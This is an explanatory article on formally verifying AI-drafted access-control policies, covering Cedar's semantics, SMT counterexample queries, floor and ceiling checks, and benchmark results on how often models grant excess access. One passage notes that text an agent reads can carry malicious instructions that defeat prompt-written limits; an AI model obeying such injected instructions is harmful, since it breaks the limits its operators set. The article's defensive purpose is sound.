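# Formal verification of AI-written security and access rules before deployment, and how far self-generated checks can be trusted

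## What are AI-written access rules, and what does it mean to verify them?

An access-control policy is a set of machine-readable rules that permit or forbid actions in a computer system, such as reading a patient's record or issuing a payment. Engineers have long written these rules by hand in specialised languages, and large language models now also draft them from instructions in ordinary English. Formal verification checks such a draft before it takes effect. A program called a solver determines whether any request would cause the policy to break a stated requirement. The result covers every possible request, which a trial run cannot do. But the solver checks the policy only against a formal statement of the requirement, which a language model often writes as well.

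Language models draft rules for several parts of a system. *Prose2Policy (P2P)* (2026) presents a pipeline that translates plain-language policies into Rego, a language for application authorisation rules, which set what a user may do once logged in. *CloudFix* (2025) uses language models to repair faulty cloud permission policies and a solver to check the repairs. Developers also use models to generate infrastructure code and security rules, as Vatsal Gupta, a senior security engineer at Apple who researches the subject independently, explained in SecurityWeek's *Silent Drift*. Infrastructure code commonly contains firewall rules, which allow or block network traffic by source, destination and port.

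A newer use is to limit AI agents, which are language models that act through software tools, for example to issue refunds for an online shop. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, sells a service that converts limits written in natural language into formal rules, and a gateway outside the agent checks each tool request against those rules (*Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026). AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* explains that the check is outside the agent because text the agent reads can carry malicious instructions, which can defeat limits written into its prompt. According to Millward's *AWS Greenlight Gives Partners A Go At AI Agent Governance* (2026), AWS is now previewing a second service, Greenlight, which turns a company's policies and procedures into fixed rules for agents.

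### How a policy decides a request

The AgentCore service stores its rules in Cedar, an open-source language that AWS developed for authorisation. *Cedar* (2024), the paper that introduced the language, describes a design that makes it possible to translate policies exactly into logic, and therefore to verify them. According to *How We Built Cedar* (2024), each rule has an effect, a scope and optional conditions. The effect is either permit or forbid, and the scope names the principals (users or programs), actions and resources that the rule concerns.

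An application sends Cedar a request for a decision. In Cedar's documentation, the request is a question: may this principal take this action on this resource in this context? The context holds circumstances such as the time of day or the network address. Cedar evaluates every rule against the request, and the order of the rules makes no difference. If any forbid rule applies, Cedar denies the request, even if permit rules also apply. If no forbid rule applies, a single permit rule is enough for access. If no rule applies, Cedar also denies the request, so an empty policy blocks everything.

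In the documentation's example, one rule permits a user, Jane, to do anything with a particular holiday photo. Another rule forbids anyone except the owner from viewing a photo tagged "Private". The holiday photo is tagged "Private" and belongs to Kevin, so Jane cannot view it.

Cedar ignores any rule that produces an error during evaluation. Its designers considered denying the request instead, but then one bad rule added to a hundred working ones could lock everybody out. The drawback of their choice is that a forbid rule that produces an error no longer protects anything.

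Cedar's documentation calls each rule a policy. *AUTOCEDAR* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that pairs a policy-writing model with a verifier, and uses "policy" to mean the whole set of rules. The second meaning is more useful for verification, because only the whole set determines the answer to a request.

A case from Zhou, Vatsa and Eiers (2026), in *RAISE*, shows why this matters. A company lets its finance managers issue payments, but only in business hours. The invoice must have approval, except when the manager is on the corporate network. A natural first attempt, here with simplified names, has one rule for the normal case and one for the exception:

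```
permit (principal, action == Action::"issuePayment", resource)
when { context.businessHours
       && principal.financeManager
       && resource.invoice.approved };

permit (principal, action == Action::"issuePayment", resource)
when { context.corporateNetwork
       && principal.financeManager };
```

The second rule omits the business-hours condition, so a manager on the corporate network can issue a payment at midnight, which the company meant to prevent. The company could add a rule that forbids every payment outside business hours, which would override both permit rules. It could instead rewrite the policy as a single permit rule that requires business hours in every case. The two repaired policies are written differently but allow exactly the same requests.

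Comparing policies in this way requires a fixed idea of which requests can occur. A schema supplies it. The schema declares the types of principal and resource, their attributes, the actions, and the fields of the context. For the payment system it would declare, among other things, that every request carries a yes-or-no value for business hours. If R is the set of all requests that the schema allows, the permit set of a policy P is

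sem(P) = { r in R : P permits r }.

Two policies are equivalent when their permit sets are the same, whatever their wording.

### Why a wrong grant is hard to see

The midnight payment would not crash anything. Vatsa and colleagues contrast this kind of fault with a memory bug such as a buffer overflow, which trips an automatic detector and stops the program. An overflow is recognisable as a defect whatever the program is for. But when one user can read another user's record, the software may be working as its owners want. Nothing in the program's behaviour distinguishes a doctor opening a patient's file from a stranger opening it. The difference depends on intent, meaning what the people responsible for the system want allowed and denied, which the code does not state.

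Rules that grant too little access tend to be noticed sooner, because people who cannot do their work complain, while people with too much access have no such reason to report it. Gupta gives the example of a rule that should apply only within one region or department. If the model omits that condition, the rule still compiles and applies everywhere, without triggering an alert. Reading the policy may not help much either. In the payment example, each rule looks reasonable, and a reader can find the fault only by comparing the exception with a restriction it was never supposed to lift.

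### From intent to enforcement

Several steps separate what an organisation wants from what its software does. People perform some of them, models or conventional programs perform others, and a proof covers only a small part of the sequence.

| Step | Who or what produces it | What a proof covers |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | The people responsible for the system, often without writing it all down | Nothing |
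| Written requirement | Usually a person | Nothing |
| Specification: a formal statement of what the policy must allow and deny | A person, a model, or a program working from pieces that either has approved | Whether its parts contradict one another, but not whether it fits the requirement |
| Policy | A model or a person | Agreement with the specification, for every request that the schema allows |
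| Check | A validator and a solver | This step yields the proof |
| Approval | A person, or a model in the reviewer's place | Nothing |
| Enforcement | The authorisation engine, using data from the application | Some properties of the engine's design, through separate proofs |

Approval can come before the policy exists, as it does in AutoCedar, a system built by Vatsa and colleagues. A human or language-model reviewer approves small pieces of the specification one at a time. A program then assembles these pieces into the full specification and keeps it fixed while the model searches for a policy that satisfies it. The model can also draft the schema, so even the vocabulary used to write the checks may come from the model.

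AWS describes a shorter chain for agents. An administrator explains which tools an agent may call, and a model translates the explanation directly into Cedar. A program derives the schema from the tool descriptions. An analysis then checks for faults that would be suspicious in almost any policy, such as a rule that allows everything or one whose conditions can never all be true. Vatsa and colleagues point out that these checks are generic. The checks do not compare the policy with a reviewed specification of what this administrator asked for.

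*Cedar* models the Cedar language in Lean, a system for writing and checking mathematical proofs, and proves important properties of the language's design. The proofs do not cover the facts about users, resources and circumstances, which Cedar's documentation leaves to the application to supply. If the application wrongly reports at midnight that it is business hours, a correct engine will approve a payment that the rule allows only during business hours.

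### What a check can settle

People who call a policy "verified" may mean that it is well formed, that it meets its specification, or that the specification matches the intent.

Cedar's validator checks a policy's form, meaning that the policy parses and uses the schema's types and attributes correctly. For example, if the schema declares age as a number, the validator rejects a rule that compares it with the text "21". This check is useful but reveals little about who gets access. When Zhou and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, both wrote valid Cedar for over 97 percent of the scenarios, but only about a third of their policies met the full specification.

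A solver checks whether a policy meets its specification. For the payment example, Zhou and colleagues use a specification with five checks. Two describe payments that the policy must allow, two set outer limits on what it may allow, and the last requires that at least one legitimate payment remain possible. The faulty policy passes every check except the limit that bars payments outside business hours.

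Now suppose that whoever wrote the specification had forgotten that limit. The same policy would pass every remaining check, so it would have a valid proof and still allow the midnight payment, even though the company's intent had not changed. No solver can detect the omission, because intent is not a formal object that it can compare with the specification. Zhou and colleagues therefore use the solver only to prove that a policy satisfies its generated specification. To judge whether the specification matches the written requirement, they use a language model and human readers on a sample of cases.

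The mismatch can also begin in the schema. Vatsa and colleagues use the example of a musician who shares an album with her band. A schema that only gives each user a role, such as "band member", would let members of any band download it. A better schema records which band made the album and who belongs to that band. Every later check can use only the terms the schema defines, so none would reveal the error in the first version.

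Testing addresses the same questions but covers only the requests the tester picks. The tester decides what the result of each request should be, then runs the policy. The payment example has four yes-or-no facts (finance manager, business hours, corporate network, approved invoice), which give sixteen possible combinations. The faulty policy and the correct one give different results for only two of them, both with a finance manager on the corporate network outside business hours. A few tests of the obvious cases could easily miss these. A tester could try all sixteen here, but realistic schemas contain amounts, names, sets and links between records, so there are soon more possible requests than any test suite can cover.

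Verification covers all possible requests at once. The solver treats the policy and the specification as logical formulas and searches for a request on which they conflict. If it finds one, it can return that request as a counterexample. If it proves that none exists, the check passes for every request the schema allows. If the schema has no field for disputed invoices, no check can determine whether the policy would pay them. Tests still have one advantage, because their expected answers can come directly from someone who knows the business, without a formal specification.

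### Self-generated verification signals

A self-generated verification signal is evidence of correctness that comes from the same system that wrote the rule. The specification itself can be such a signal. In AutoCedar, the model proposes which requests each sentence of the requirement constrains, then proposes a short Cedar condition for each sentence. The solver checks the finished policy independently of the model, but it checks against a specification that the model first proposed.

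A model can also write its own tests by listing sample requests and the decision it predicts for each. The engine runs these tests independently of the model, but the predicted decisions may rest on the same misinterpretation as the policy. In self-review, the model is given its policy and the requirement again and produces a verdict or a score, without using an engine. AutoCedar's "model review" has a language model judge each piece of the specification in place of a person. A different model from the one that proposed the piece can do this, which makes the review less self-generated, though both models may still miss the same errors.

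The remaining kind is agreement between repeated attempts. An operator gives the model the same requirement several times and treats matching answers as a sign of reliability. With Cedar the comparison can be exact, because a solver can determine whether two policies permit the same requests even when their text differs. But agreement measures only consistency, and an ambiguous sentence in the requirement may lead every attempt to the same mistake.

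All four signals can fail together. Suppose a model treats the corporate-network exception as lifting the business-hours restriction too. Its policy will allow midnight payments, and its specification will contain no limit against them. Its tests will list such a payment as legitimate, its review will find nothing wrong, and a second attempt may well produce an equivalent policy. The solver's proof would still be sound. Exposing the error would take something from outside the loop, such as a manager who sees the midnight request and objects, or a gold policy (an independently built reference version that evaluators treat as correct).

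## How does a solver check a policy before it is deployed?

A solver works on logical formulas, so a program must first translate the policy and the requirement into formulas. The solver can then search for a counterexample without running the policy.

Policy checkers use SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solvers. A formula is satisfiable if some choice of values makes it true. The theories are built-in rules for kinds of data such as numbers, text and sets. They let a solver determine that no text both starts with "cs240/" and equals "exam.pdf". Without them, a solver would treat the two conditions as unrelated yes-or-no facts.

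### From policy to formula

The translation starts with the schema, which fixes the unknowns. In the payment example, four facts matter:

- M: the person making the request is a finance manager
- B: it is business hours
- A: the invoice has approval
- N: the request comes from the corporate network

Each rule becomes a formula that is true for exactly the requests to which the rule applies. The translator then combines the rules as the authorisation engine would:

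P = (permit 1 or permit 2 or ...) and not (forbid 1 or forbid 2 or ...)

P can stand for both the policy and its formula, because the formula is true for exactly the requests in the permit set. An empty policy has no permit rules, so its formula is false for every request. This matches Cedar, which denies requests by default.

The company meant the network exception to lift only the need for approval, not the limit to business hours. The correct policy and the faulty one, which has a separate rule for the exception, become:

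correct = M and B and (A or N)

faulty = (M and B and A) or (M and N)

Adding a rule that forbids payments outside business hours puts "and B" after the whole faulty formula, and the result simplifies to the correct one. The two repairs therefore permit the same requests, even though they are worded differently.

The letters M, B, A and N simplify the real policy a little. In Cedar, A is true when the invoice's status equals the text "approved", so "not A" covers every other text the field could hold. The sixteen combinations of the letters therefore represent far more than sixteen actual requests.

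### A query and its counterexample

To find out whether the faulty policy allows anything that the correct one does not, a program asks the solver to satisfy "faulty and not correct". In SMT-LIB, the standard input language for these solvers, the query is short:

```
(declare-const M Bool)
(declare-const B Bool)
(declare-const A Bool)
(declare-const N Bool)
(assert (or (and M B A) (and M N)))   ; the faulty policy permits it
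(assert (not (and M B (or A N))))     ; the correct policy denies it
(check-sat)
(get-model)
```

The solver can answer without listing the combinations. The faulty policy permits nothing unless M is true. With M true, the correct policy denies a request only if B is false or if A and N are both false. But if A and N are both false, the faulty policy denies the request too. So B must be false, and then the faulty policy can permit the request only through N. A can take either value, which leaves two wrongly permitted requests:

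| Finance manager (M) | Business hours (B) | Approved invoice (A) | Corporate network (N) | Faulty policy | Correct policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Permits | Permits |
| Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Permits | Permits |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Permits | Permits |
| Yes | No | No | Yes | Permits | Denies |
| Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Permits | Denies |

Both policies deny the other eleven combinations. The reverse query, "correct and not faulty", has no solution, so the faulty policy grants every combination it should, plus two that it should deny.

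Zhou and colleagues show a counterexample that Cedar's tools returned for a policy that broke the business-hours limit. In it, a finance manager, "P0", asks to issue a payment for invoice "I0", with the business-hours field set to false and the corporate-network field set to true. The solver generates the names and fills any field that does not matter with an arbitrary legal value. In another of their counterexamples, the invoice's status is an empty string, which the schema allows although no accountant would enter it.

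### Other questions in the same form

Many other questions about a policy can be answered by searching for a request. In the table, capital letters stand for whole policies and small letters for single rules. The letters p and q stand for permit rules, and f stands for a forbid rule.

| Question | Formula to satisfy | Meaning if there is no solution |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion: does Q allow everything that P allows? | P and not Q | It does |
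| Equivalence: do P and Q allow the same requests? | (P and not Q) or (Q and not P) | They do |
| Conflict: does f cancel p completely? | p and not f | p has no effect |
| Redundancy: does p add anything to q? | p and not q | q already covers p |
| Vacuity: can p ever apply? | p | It never applies |
| Vacuity: can p ever fail to apply? | not p | It applies to every request |

A tool should test for vacuity before it reports a conflict or a redundancy. If p can never apply, then "p and not f" has no solution, and p would appear to conflict with every forbid rule in the policy.

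AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* describes an open-source tool for answering questions of this kind. The tool tests whether each of two policies permits everything the other does, so it can classify a new policy as equivalent to the old one, more permissive, less permissive, or incomparable, meaning that each permits something the other denies. It also looks for permit rules that have no effect because of another permit rule or a forbid rule, conditions that can never be true, and actions that the policy denies to everyone. In AgentCore, AWS runs this analysis while a customer writes a policy.

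In AWS's example, users of a photo-sharing site can view their own photos and any public image file. A developer splits this rule into three: one permits owners, one permits image files, and one forbids access to private files. The tool classifies the new version as less permissive. If O means that the user owns the photo, I that it is an image file, and V that it is private, the policy has changed from "O or (I and not V)" to "(O or I) and not V". The two differ exactly when "O and V" holds, so owners can no longer view their own private photos. The developer can fix this by applying the privacy condition only to the image rule.

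### Floors, ceilings and liveness

These comparisons need a second policy, and a new system may have no trusted version to compare with. Engineers can instead state bounds. Zhou and colleagues define three types of check, each with a reference policy R and a domain D, the set of requests that the check covers (here, requests by a person to issue a payment).

| Check | Definition | How the solver tests it |
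|---|---|---|
| Ceiling: within D, P may allow only what R allows | sem(P) ∩ D ⊆ sem(R) | "D and P and not R" must have no solution |
| Floor: within D, P must allow everything that R allows | sem(R) ∩ D ⊆ sem(P) | "D and R and not P" must have no solution |
| Liveness: within D, P must allow at least one request that R allows | sem(P) ∩ sem(R) ∩ D ≠ ∅ | "D and P and R" must have a solution |

When a ceiling or floor check fails, the solver's solution is the counterexample. A failed liveness check has no counterexample, because the check fails only when no request satisfies it.

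The five checks for the payment policy appear below, along with their results for the faulty policy and for two extreme ones:

| Check | Reference policy | Faulty policy | Empty policy | Policy that permits everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floor | M and B and A and not N | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Floor | M and B and N | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Ceiling | M and (A or N) | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Ceiling | B | Fail | Pass | Fail |
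| Liveness | M and B and (A or N) | Pass | Fail | Pass |

Together, the two floors cover exactly the three requests that the correct policy permits, and so does the overlap of the two ceilings, so only one permit set can pass. Without the business-hours ceiling, a policy could permit or deny each of three more requests: those a finance manager makes outside business hours with an approved invoice, from the corporate network, or both. Eight different permit sets would then pass, including that of the faulty policy.

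A verification plan, meaning the full collection of such checks, can also be too weak in a way that is hard to notice. Some of its checks may be vacuous, meaning that every policy passes them. A floor is vacuous if its reference policy permits nothing within its domain, which the solver can detect by finding that "D and R" has no solution. A ceiling is vacuous if its reference policy permits everything within its domain, in which case "D and not R" has no solution. Vatsa and colleagues explain that AutoCedar, which assembles its floors and ceilings from small approved conditions, requires each condition to allow some but not all of the requests in its scope.

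A policy that permits nothing would pass a plan made only of ceilings, even meaningful ones. Nobody could get any work done under such a policy. Floors and liveness checks prevent this. A floor is stricter because it lists every request that must succeed, while a liveness check needs only one permitted request.

Vatsa and colleagues note that the target in AutoCedar covers only actions that the requirements document allows or restricts. If the document never mentions deleting invoices, a stray rule that lets anyone delete them would pass the check.

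### From change-impact analysis to Zelkova

Researchers were comparing policies this way well before language models wrote any. In *Verification and Change-Impact Analysis of Access-Control Policies*, Fisler, Krishnamurthi and colleagues (2005) presented Margrave, a tool for policies written in XACML, an industry standard. They observed that organisations rarely have a complete formal list of requirements. An administrator who hurriedly fixes a leak still needs to know what else the fix changed. Margrave compares the old policy with the new one and lists every kind of request whose answer differs, a method they called change-impact analysis.

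One example is a university's grading policy. Faculty can assign both internal and external grades, and the university wants teaching assistants to handle internal grades only. A careless edit gives the assistants the same rights as faculty. Margrave lists eight newly permitted cases, four of which involve external grades, which the edit should not have affected. An attentive administrator could find the mistake from that list without writing any formal properties, but the method relies on someone reading the list and knowing what the edit was for.

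Margrave stored each policy as a decision diagram instead of using an SMT solver. A decision diagram is a graph that branches on one yes-or-no fact at a time until it reaches a decision. Comparing two versions of the policy for a working conference-management system, with fifty such facts, took two milliseconds. But the tool handled only part of XACML and left out complex conditions and most data types. Margrave later gained a query language, and Racket's *The Margrave Tool for Policy Analysis* writes the comparison as a formula for requests that one version permits and the other does not. For the sample query, the tool returns a case in which a person who is both an author and a reviewer asks to read a paper. That person is assigned to review the paper but has a conflict of interest with it.

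*Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT* (Backes, Bolignano and colleagues, 2018) describes Zelkova, which AWS built to analyse its customers' cloud access policies. These policies consist of "allow" and "deny" statements, which Zelkova combines in the same way as the formula for P above. It encodes names and file paths as text, and internet addresses as strings of bits.

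One of their examples compares two policies for a course's files. Policy X lets students read the exam and teaching assistants read both the exam and the answers. Policy Y lets everybody read everything in the folder, except that students cannot read the answers. Zelkova proves that Y permits everything that X permits. Y also permits much more, because its only restriction applies to students. Anyone outside the university can read the answers, the exam and any class roster in the same folder.

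Zelkova's users write requirements as policies too, so they don't have to learn a separate specification language. Suppose the university wants its files read only from its own private network. An administrator writes a policy that permits reading from that network and permits every unrelated action from anywhere. If Zelkova proves that the real policy permits no more than this one, the requirement holds.

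Wildcards in file paths, such as `cs240/*`, make the general problem hard. Backes and colleagues classify it as PSPACE-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. No known method solves all such problems quickly. Real policies are mostly much easier than the worst case. In a sample of one million questions, Zelkova answered 99 percent within 160 milliseconds. It ran several solvers in parallel and took the first answer. By 2018, AWS's services were calling it between a few million and tens of millions of times a day. The abstract for a later talk, SoS-VO's *Zelkova*, gives a figure of over a billion solver queries a day.

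### Cedar's symbolic compiler

Zelkova's developers had to analyze AWS's older permissions language as it was, after it had grown to suit customers. Cedar's designers could choose features with analysis in mind. They kept the language small enough for Cedar's symbolic compiler to translate its policies into a class of formulas that solvers can decide, given enough time.

*SymCert* (Torlak, 2026) works through an example from an online learning platform. A policy permits any user to take a course in the category "CS" with level "100". The analysis checks whether this policy denies everything. The compiler creates an unknown course, a function that gives each course's level, and another that gives the categories above each course. The solver then searches for a course that has "CS" above it and "100" as its level. It finds one, "Lean 101", so the policy does not deny everything.

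However, the solver's raw answer also places a category called "All" above itself, which a real hierarchy cannot do. The compiler rules out such loops only among the items that the policy can reach, because ruling them out for every possible item would make the formulas much harder to solve and lead to timeouts. Another program therefore repairs the answer by keeping the solver's choices for the reachable items and removing the hierarchy above every other item. It then discards the infinitely many items that the solver's functions describe but the example does not need. The result is an ordinary Cedar request in which a user, Alice, takes "Lean 101".

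Torlak proved two properties of such analyses in Lean, a system for machine-checked mathematics. An analysis is sound if its positive results are correct. For example, if it reports that a policy denies everything, the engine denies every well-formed request. An analysis is complete if every counterexample it gives is real, which in this example means that the engine would permit that request. The proofs cover five analyses, which check whether a policy denies everything, whether it allows everything, whether one policy includes another, whether two policies are equivalent, and whether two policies are disjoint (no request passes both). According to Torlak, Zelkova's encoding is sound but not complete, so it can raise false alarms.

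The proofs took 505 hours of work, compared with 158 for the programs they cover, and exposed subtle bugs in the compiler. Once the common parts were finished, a developer could program and prove all five analyses in one working day. Torlak also ran a demonstration tool on the eight example applications that Cedar's developers publish. For every application, the median query took under 20 milliseconds to generate and under 40 to solve. The tool found likely authoring mistakes in three of the applications.

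Cedar's developers have proved related facts about the language itself, including that forbid rules always override permit rules and that requests are denied by default. They have also proved that if a policy passes the validator and the data fits the schema, the policy will not produce a type error, such as comparing a number with text.

Some errors can still occur. Suppose a rule forbids a payment when its amount plus a surcharge exceeds a limit. If the sum is too large for a 64-bit number, the rule produces an error, so Cedar ignores the rule and the payment may go through. The symbolic compiler represents such errors in its formulas, so a solver can search for a request that triggers one. Vatsa and colleagues report that AutoCedar runs this search for every scope, in addition to checking its floors and ceilings.

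### What the proof takes on trust

A proof about a formula is useful only if the formula means the same as the policy. Torlak's theorems establish this for the version of the compiler written in Lean. AWS's production service runs a separate version written in Rust, and developers compare the two every day on random inputs. These tests are good evidence that the versions agree, but the production code itself has not been proved correct.

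The theorems also assume that the solver is correct. Tinelli, in *Scalable Proof Production and Checking in SMT*, explains that modern solvers are too large and complex to prove correct. Random testing has exposed hundreds of bugs in Z3 and cvc5, the two leading solvers, and their developers have fixed them. If a solver returns a false counterexample, an engineer can run the request through the authorisation engine and see that it fails, but if the solver wrongly reports that no counterexample exists, the engineer has no request to test. Tinelli proposes that solvers produce a proof of each answer for a separate program to check, although this has historically slowed solvers and often forced users to switch off their more sophisticated techniques.

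The result also depends on the schema and on assumptions about the data. The solver considers every set of users and resources that the schema allows, including ones the organisation will never have. In the grading example, Fisler and colleagues wanted to ensure that nobody could both assign and receive external grades. Margrave found a counterexample in which a faculty member was also a student, so they added a constraint that no one holds both roles. The proof then succeeds, but it depends on the university keeping the roles apart, which the policy does not enforce. When they later gave faculty members' relatives the right to take courses, the problem returned because a professor could be married to another professor.

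Cedar's analyses also make a more basic assumption, that every user or resource named in a policy or request exists in the data and that the hierarchy has no loops. Torlak notes that without this assumption, missing records would produce counterexamples to almost any interesting property. The guarantee does not apply if an application supplies incomplete data.

### Where the solver gives no answer

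Sometimes the solver neither proves the property nor finds a counterexample. Zelkova returns "unknown" if a policy uses a feature that it cannot translate or if the solvers run out of time. Backes and colleagues found that small changes to a query could turn an easy problem into one that never finished. In one case, two general-purpose solvers could not determine whether any text matches the pattern `ab*b*b*b` but not `a*b*b*b`, where each asterisk stands for any characters. A person can see that none does, because the first pattern only adds a requirement to the second. AWS wrote its own solver for such cases. A company that uses these tools before deployment has to decide how to handle an "unknown", and the cautious choice is to treat it as a failed check.

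The solver can only partly check other requirements, because they depend on facts outside the policy. Cedar evaluates each request separately and keeps no record of earlier ones. To enforce a rule such as "no more than ten downloads an hour", the application must therefore keep a counter and pass its value with each request. According to Vatsa and colleagues, AutoCedar's special check for rate limits confirms only that the rule refers to the counter and the threshold. It cannot verify that the application counts correctly.

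The same applies to rules about who did what. A policy can prevent people from approving their own invoices if each invoice records its creator, and a solver can check that rule for every possible creator. This check does not cover whether the application records the right person. Zhou and colleagues excluded from their dataset any requirement that depends on history the schema does not represent, on totals across the whole system, or on reasoning about how the system's state changes.

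The order of an AI agent's actions often matters. For example, an agent should look up a purchase before refunding it. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) reports that AWS has released a policy language, Dogwood, whose rules can refer to what an agent has already done. With Cedar alone, the application has to store that history and supply it with each request, and the solver doesn't check whether it is accurate.

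## How often do AI-written policies grant the wrong access?

Evaluators can use the queries that check a single policy to measure how well language models write policies in general. They give a model many requirements and have a solver check each policy it writes. Published success rates range from 15 to 100 percent, and much of that spread comes from differences in what the studies gave the model and what they counted as correct.

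### Valid code, wrong permissions

Zhou and colleagues built CedarInstruct, a dataset for training and testing models that write Cedar. Its main part has 5,800 scenarios from 44 domains, such as invoice approval. For each scenario, a program sampled a combination of rules from hand-written templates, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 turned the rules into a requirement in plain English. AutoCedar, also using GPT-5.5, then produced a schema, a verification plan and a policy that passes the plan. The researchers set aside 375 scenarios for testing.

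Each tested model received the requirement and the schema but not the plan, and wrote one policy per scenario without feedback from the verifier. GPT-6 Astra wrote valid Cedar 97.87 percent of the time, but only 33.60 percent of its policies (126 of 375) passed every check in their plans. Claude Opus 5 wrote valid Cedar every time, but only 30.67 percent of its policies (115 of 375) passed every check.

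A policy counts as incorrect if it fails even one check, and plans in the dataset average between seven and eight checks. Astra passed 68.70 percent of individual checks and Opus 5 passed 72.82 percent, so many of the rejected policies were partly right. But a partly right policy can still allow midnight payments if the check it fails is the ceiling that bars them.

The errors lean towards granting too much access. Astra failed 35.7 percent of its ceiling checks, which test for excess access, and 20.3 percent of the checks for required access. The gap was wider for Opus 5, which failed 39.6 and 12.4 percent. These are percentages of checks, so we can't tell from them how many policies contained at least one wrong grant.

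A model also wrote the plans, working from the same English text that the tested models received. If AutoCedar misinterpreted a requirement, a faithful policy would fail and an unfaithful one could pass. The researchers checked only a sample of the plans for such errors. GPT-5.5, which helped build the dataset, may share AutoCedar's interpretation of the requirements. It wrote valid Cedar in only 82.93 percent of cases yet passed 38.13 percent of the plans. About 46 percent of its valid policies passed, compared with 34 percent for Astra and 31 percent for Opus 5. The researchers leave GPT-5.5 out of their comparisons for this reason.

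But faulty plans probably do not explain most of the failures. When Vatsa and colleagues tested AutoCedar on other scenarios, 19 of 197 plans conflicted with an independently built gold policy. An error rate near one in ten would distort the scores, but it could hardly make a mostly correct model fail two thirds of the time.

### What training fixed

Zhou and colleagues also trained two open Qwen models, with 9 and 27 billion parameters. The first stage, supervised fine-tuning, used 4,386 scenarios to teach the models to reproduce verified policies.

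| Model | Valid Cedar before | Valid Cedar after | Whole plan passed before | Whole plan passed after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 45.07% | 99.20% | 2.67% | 42.93% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 79.73% | 99.73% | 28.80% | 46.40% |

The "before" figures are for models given a long prompt that included a guide to Cedar's syntax. With a plain prompt, almost none of the untrained models' policies were valid.

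For the larger model, much of the gain came from learning the language. Of the valid policies it wrote before training, 36.1 percent were already correct, slightly more than for Astra. The smaller model started at 5.9 percent and rose to 43.3 percent, so it probably learned something about authorisation as well. Another pass over the training data left the smaller model's score unchanged.

The second stage was reinforcement learning, in which a model writes its own policies and learns from their scores. The simplest version gave a policy a reward of 1 if it passed the whole plan and 0 otherwise. The method, called GRPO, samples eight policies for a scenario and compares each reward with the average of the group:

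advantage of policy k = (reward of k − average reward) / (standard deviation + a small constant)

Training makes policies with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. If all eight policies fail, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that scenario. This happened in 38.57 percent of the groups for the smaller model and 33.06 percent for the larger one, and these were the scenarios where the models most needed to improve. Pass-or-fail training raised the smaller model's score by 0.54 points and lowered the larger one's by 1.60.

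The fine-tuned 9B model's score rose from 42.93 to 64.00 percent when it could see its failed checks and counterexamples and try again. The score rose only to 45.33 percent when the model was told just that the policy had failed, so most of the improvement came from the details of the failure.

RAISE-OC, the most successful of the six training methods compared, brings these details into training. When all eight policies fail, it selects up to four of the most frequently failed checks. It puts each in a separate prompt, with a counterexample if the solver has one, and samples eight new policies across those prompts. The model won't have these hints in actual use, so the method weights each piece of a sampled policy by the ratio of its probability without the hint to its probability with it. This gives little weight to successes that depended entirely on the hint.

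With this method, the 9B model reached 46.93 percent, a gain of 15 scenarios over fine-tuning, and the 27B model reached 48.00 percent, a gain of 6. Two other methods used the same descriptions of failed checks without a comparable gain. These results come from one training run per method, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

The 9B model beat Astra by more than 13 points, but the comparison favours it. It had trained on about 5,400 scenarios from the same 44 domains, with plans from the same pipeline, and may have learned AutoCedar's way of interpreting ambiguous sentences. Some of what it learned carried over to CedarBench, a separately built set of 221 tasks, where it passed 43.44 percent of the plans, up from none before training. Astra and Opus 5 were not run on that set.

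Training on one organisation's rules had a far larger effect. Zhou and colleagues created a synthetic organisation with a fixed schema and six actions, such as reading and approving documents. The fine-tuned 9B model at first passed 7.81 percent of the organisation's test cases. After training on 1,024 of the organisation's other cases, it passed 94.92 percent (243 of 256), even though every test case combined rules in a way it had not seen. Errors can therefore become rare when the vocabulary is narrow and the same kinds of rule recur, at least where every training case has a reliable plan.

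### Rebuilding real cloud policies

*Exploring Large Language Models for Access Control Policy Synthesis and Summarization* (Vatsa, Hall and Eiers, 2025) starts from existing policies instead of generated plans. It uses 580 policies in AWS's permissions language, of which 41 came from AWS user forums and the rest are altered versions of those 41. A model explained a policy in English, in enough detail for someone else to reconstruct it. The same model then rebuilt the policy in a fresh session from the explanation alone, and a solver compared the result with the original.

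Most reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering, rebuilt an equivalent policy in 86.4 to 93.7 percent of cases. Claude, also tested as a reasoning model, was an outlier at 36.0 percent. Non-reasoning models scored 15.4 to 45.8 percent. The abstract reports only the best score in each group, 93.7 and 45.8 percent.

The researchers then gave each reasoning model a policy and twenty requests, ten allowed and ten denied, and asked it to predict the decisions. The models got only 59.1 to 67.9 percent right, when guessing would give about 50. They did much better at rebuilding policies, perhaps because a detailed explanation can restate a policy almost line by line. A model may therefore be able to rebuild the text without working out what its rules do together, which it must do to predict a decision.

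Similar explanations also didn't show that two policies granted the same access. The researchers had each model explain its rebuilt policy and measured how close the two explanations were in meaning. All the reasoning models scored between 90.7 and 96.0 percent, including Claude, whose rebuilt policies usually granted different access from the originals. The study used 2025 models such as Grok 3, so current ones may well do better on every measure.

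### What "100% correctness" counts

In *Say What You Mean*, Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2025) test LACE, a system that turns descriptions of smart-home rules into structured records with a subject, resource, action, effect and list of conditions. They tested four models on a dataset of 500 policies, 200 of which language models had generated. They report that the models' first attempts were 96 to 99 percent accurate, and that all four reached 100 percent after LACE's verification step.

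A solver plays only a small part in that step. To check meaning, LACE turns each record back into an English sentence, and a language model checks whether it matches the original description. The solver checks for conflicts between policies, such as one allowing and another denying the same request, but never compares the set of requests a policy permits with a reference set. Cheng and colleagues say they judged correctness with a mix of automated checks and human annotation.

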